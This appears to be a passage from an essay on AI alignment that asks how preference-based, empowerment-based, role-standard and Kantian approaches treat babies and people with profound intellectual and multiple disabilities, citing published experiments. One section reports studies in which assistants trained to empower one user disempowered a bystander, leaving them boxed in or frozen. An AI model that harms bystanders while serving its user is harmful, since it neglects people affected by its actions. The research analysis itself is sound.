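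Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for handling preferences that change and find faults in all of them. Serving a person's initial preferences would avoid judging the AI by preferences it had shaped, but for a newborn it would turn milk, warmth and company into lifelong goals. A system could instead use the preferences the child would have developed without the AI. That works acceptably if the parents are good, but if they neglect the child, the system would serve only the low expectations that neglect would have produced.

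Their most cautious rule lets an AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. This gives infants some protection, because almost any adult would prefer to have had an ear infection treated in childhood. It gives no guidance on which school to choose, since different schools produce adults who disagree. The rule could even block a vaccination if the newborn counts as one of the versions, because newborns dislike needles. The designer would then have to override the newborn's dislike, which again means judging what is good for the child.

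Future endorsement gives no guidance at all for a woman with lifelong PIMD, who has no later self to give it.

### Empowerment

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that doesn't infer a person's goals. Instead, it widens the range of outcomes the person can bring about and lets them pursue whichever they want. The paper measures this range as "empowerment". In simple settings, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations the person could reach in a set number of steps. In general, it is the greatest possible mutual information between the person's actions and the situation that follows, which is the most an observer could learn about that situation from the actions. Empowerment is 0 for someone whose actions make no difference to what happens.

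They first tested it on a grid where blocks stood on all four sides of a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know which square the person wanted to reach.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two options, one correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two options, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square | 50% | 2.27 |
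| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

In the cases where goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the square the person wanted, and the person then waited beside it and gave no further clues. Something similar could happen to someone who stops signalling because nobody responds. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block without any clues.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play a game in which they landed a spacecraft with an AI copilot. The players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's training included a rough version of empowerment, and 17 per cent when it did not. Giving empowerment too much weight made the copilot hover instead of landing. A nursery system with the same fault might keep a baby awake, because babies can't control anything while they sleep.

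Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, compare their assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make its own decisions instead of choosing an outcome for it. They measure effective empowerment, the influence of the actions a person actually tends to take, and their method works in more complex settings. In tests with simulated cooks in three kitchens from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, it scored 72, 8.4 and 91, against 60, 6 and 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards. A mathematical result links empowerment to how well people achieve their goals, but it assumes that the person could eventually reach every possible situation, which is plainly false of someone with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD).

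Measuring empowerment by the logarithm of the number of outcomes a person can bring about favours people who control very little. Suppose a man with PIMD can only tense or relax one arm, and nothing responds. He can bring about only one outcome, so his empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A switch that starts music gives him two outcomes, or 1 bit. His sister would have to go from 1,000 possible outcomes to 2,000 to gain as much. A system that added up everyone's empowerment would therefore have a strong reason to give him the switch. Better sensors would also help. If the switch misreads him 20 per cent of the time, he has only about 0.28 bits, and cutting the errors to 5 per cent raises this to about 0.71.

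Babies also have some power through other people. If crying reliably brings a parent, the baby can make something happen, and a system that ignores cries takes that power away. This is a good reason to answer cries, and it doesn't depend on knowing what the baby wants.

The measure fails when changes in a person's welfare don match changes in their control. A woman who cannot act at all scores 0 with or without a toothache, so relieving her pain does not raise her score. A switch that let the man choose between two equally painful positions would raise his score as much as one that let him choose between music and silence. A stair gate counts as reducing a one-year-old's options, at least if the system doesn't look far enough ahead to account for a fall.

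Du and colleagues tested copilots with a simulated pilot that never touched the controls. The pilot never landed alone, but landed 5.9 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 9.7 per cent with one designed to empower it. The copilots could help an inactive pilot because they were also rewarded for landing in the right place, and the empowering one estimated control from random trial flights instead of from the pilot's actions. A carer could likewise help a woman who cannot move by imagining what she might do if she could, but this would credit her with abilities she does not have. Effective empowerment avoids this error and gives her a score of 0.

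Systems that empower their users can also harm the people around them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to 400 randomly generated grids and trained assistants to help one user. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander with less control than a randomly moving assistant did in 27 to 56 per cent of grids. For assistants that inferred the user's goals, the range was 49 to 96 per cent, with the highest figure coming from those that could freeze the bystander for three steps. In one grid, the bystander started behind a box in a corner. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it there because the user never had a goal in that corner.

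If the system serves only its parents, a baby is in much the same position as that bystander. Yang and colleagues tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. In the 106 grids where an empowering assistant had harmed the bystander, this increased the bystander's control in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Counting people directly therefore matters as much for empowerment as for preferences. Even between parents and children, maximising empowerment can lead to odd advice. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child leaves a family with fewer holiday options, and that nobody wants an assistant to prevent them from having one for that reason.

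### Standards for a role

People who hire a childminder expect standards that don't depend on how much each parent loves the child. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet similar standards, suited to each system's job. They think a good general assistant admits uncertainty about what its user wants, doesn't pretend that hard choices are easy, lets the user's values develop without manipulating the user, and refuses to harm others. They argue that much current training already works this way, since raters who judge whether an answer is harmless are applying a standard more than expressing a wish.

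A home system could be required never to turn down the baby monitor without checking on the baby. A system for an adult with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) might have to look for pain whenever behaviour suddenly changes. Such rules would protect even people whom nobody loves, and a system could follow them without estimating anyone's utility. They would be less helpful for rare decisions that nobody foresaw. An assistant's duties towards its user also don't protect a baby who isn't the user, so the baby has to rely on the assistant's duty to avoid harming others.

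Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate the standards, whose authority comes from fair agreement among "relevantly-situated rational actors". Babies and people with PIMD have a lot at stake but cannot negotiate. In a bargain for mutual advantage, they would also have nothing to offer and could not walk away from a deal. The proposal allows hypothetical agreement, so a baby need not take part, but someone still has to work out what the baby would accept. The proposal handles these cases better in its more demanding version, which requires a standard to be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. A trustee could then object for the baby, as Scanlon suggests.

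A baby has no AI system of its own to fall back on when people can't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' reassurance that disagreement is often no great loss, because each person can run a separate system, therefore doesn't apply to babies. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that participatory methods in general leave groups to work out and communicate their own values, and so may favour groups with the means to do so. A sensible negotiation would therefore reserve places for independent advocates, nurses and families, and give them a veto over minimum protections. They would have the same conflicts of interest as other guardians, but would at least have to defend their standards in public.

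### Kantian respect

In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) objects that Russell's approach treats people like clever animals. Following Immanuel Kant, Wright values people's capacity to act out of respect for the moral law and thinks a machine should model people as having that capacity. In Wright's example, a patient needs a treatment but refuses it because she is afraid of the pain. A machine that satisfies preferences might decide that she really wants the treatment and manipulate her into it. A Kantian machine would instead respect her refusal first, then help her with the fear.

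Wright complains that, at best, Russell's machine would "treat me like a child who refuses to take her medicine". The complaint is reasonable coming from an adult, but the Kantian machine also needs a way to decide what to do for children who refuse their medicine. Wright bases moral and legal rights on the same rational capacity. A newborn doesn't have it yet and a woman with lifelong profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) never will, so on a strict reading the theory excludes both, as does Russell's definition of a preference.

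Some Kantians would include them because they belong to a rational kind, but this defence has the weaknesses already described. Christine Korsgaard offers a better argument in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She argues that only rational beings can make moral laws, but that these laws can protect others. When people pursue their own good, they assume that it matters how things go for them, and things can also go well or badly for an animal. This reasoning plainly covers babies and people with PIMD. But it protects them because they have a good of their own, so a machine that followed it would have to promote their welfare, and the Kantian ideas about respecting a person's will would add little.

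### The preferentist's reply

A defender of preference satisfaction can object that somebody chose the ten capabilities and decided what a good childminder does, so a machine that follows these standards is carrying out that person's preferences about how other people should live. Carroll and colleagues find that even picking the "correct" version of one adult's changing preferences requires a moral choice, so picking a whole theory of the good requires a larger one. Officials with confident views about welfare have done disabled people a lot of harm. On this view, if a machine has to follow someone's opinion about how a person should live, it should follow that person's own.

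That argument is strong for adults who have considered preferences and can object when a machine gets them wrong. It is much weaker for infants and people with PIMD, because a preference-based system also depends on other people's opinions about them. Its designers decide what the system assumes before it has any evidence, which movements count as choices, and how strong the resulting preferences are on a common scale. Calling the result the baby's own preference hides those decisions, whereas the judgement behind a rule such as "treat toothache" is explicit, so a parent or doctor can challenge it.

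Some judgements about what is good are less doubtful than others. People who disagree about whether the woman with PIMD should have the operation on her spine can still agree that she should have pain relief afterwards. A designer who refused to include pain relief in the objective, for fear of imposing a theory of the good, would leave her in pain on nights when nobody could tell what she wanted.
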